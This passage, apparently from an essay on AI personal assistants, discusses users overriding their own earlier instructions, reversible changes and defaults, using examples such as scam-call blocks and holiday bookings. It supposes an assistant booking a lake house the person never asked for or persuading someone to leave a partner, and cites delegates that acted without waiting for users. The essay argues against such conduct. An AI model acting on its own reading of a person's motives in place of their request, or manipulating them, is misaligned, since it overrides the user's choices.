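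Users will eventually want to override their own earlier instructions. Suppose someone who has blocked scam calls becomes convinced that a caller is their grandson and orders the assistant to put him through. The block exists for exactly this situation, but the caller might be the grandson. Ben-Moshe notes that philosophers discuss a similar conflict in medicine, when a patient with dementia opposes the instructions they signed while well. Users have an advantage over such patients because they can decide beforehand how to cancel an instruction. They might require an hour's delay or a call to the grandson's usual number, which would preserve the protection they asked for while still letting them change their mind.

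### Changes that people can undo

Keeping changes reversible limits the damage from a mistaken model of the person's preferences. If the assistant books a refundable room at the lake and the person objects, they lose a few minutes. Mistakes are usually harder to correct when the assistant has persuaded someone to leave their partner or made them stop caring about their friends, because the person may have changed and no longer object.

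A change can do harm even if the person can cancel it. Automatic pension enrolment works because many people never get round to opting out. A person who would not have picked the lake house might leave the booking in place, and the assistant would then record their inaction as approval. It would be worse if the refund period expired before they noticed the change.

An assistant can avoid this by making the request the default. It books a refundable room at the seaside, as the person asked, and then tells them about the lake house, so they go to the seaside if they do nothing. If only a non-refundable seaside room is available, the assistant has a good reason to ask before paying.

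This default favours the person's original choice, as vetoes do, and some people will miss a better holiday because they didn't read a message. Delegates that acted without waiting for their users appeared to earn groups a little more in the chip-trading game, and booking the lake without asking might also please more people on average. Those gains would go to people whose motives the assistant had read correctly, while someone who had chosen the sea to meet a friend there would be sent to the wrong place.
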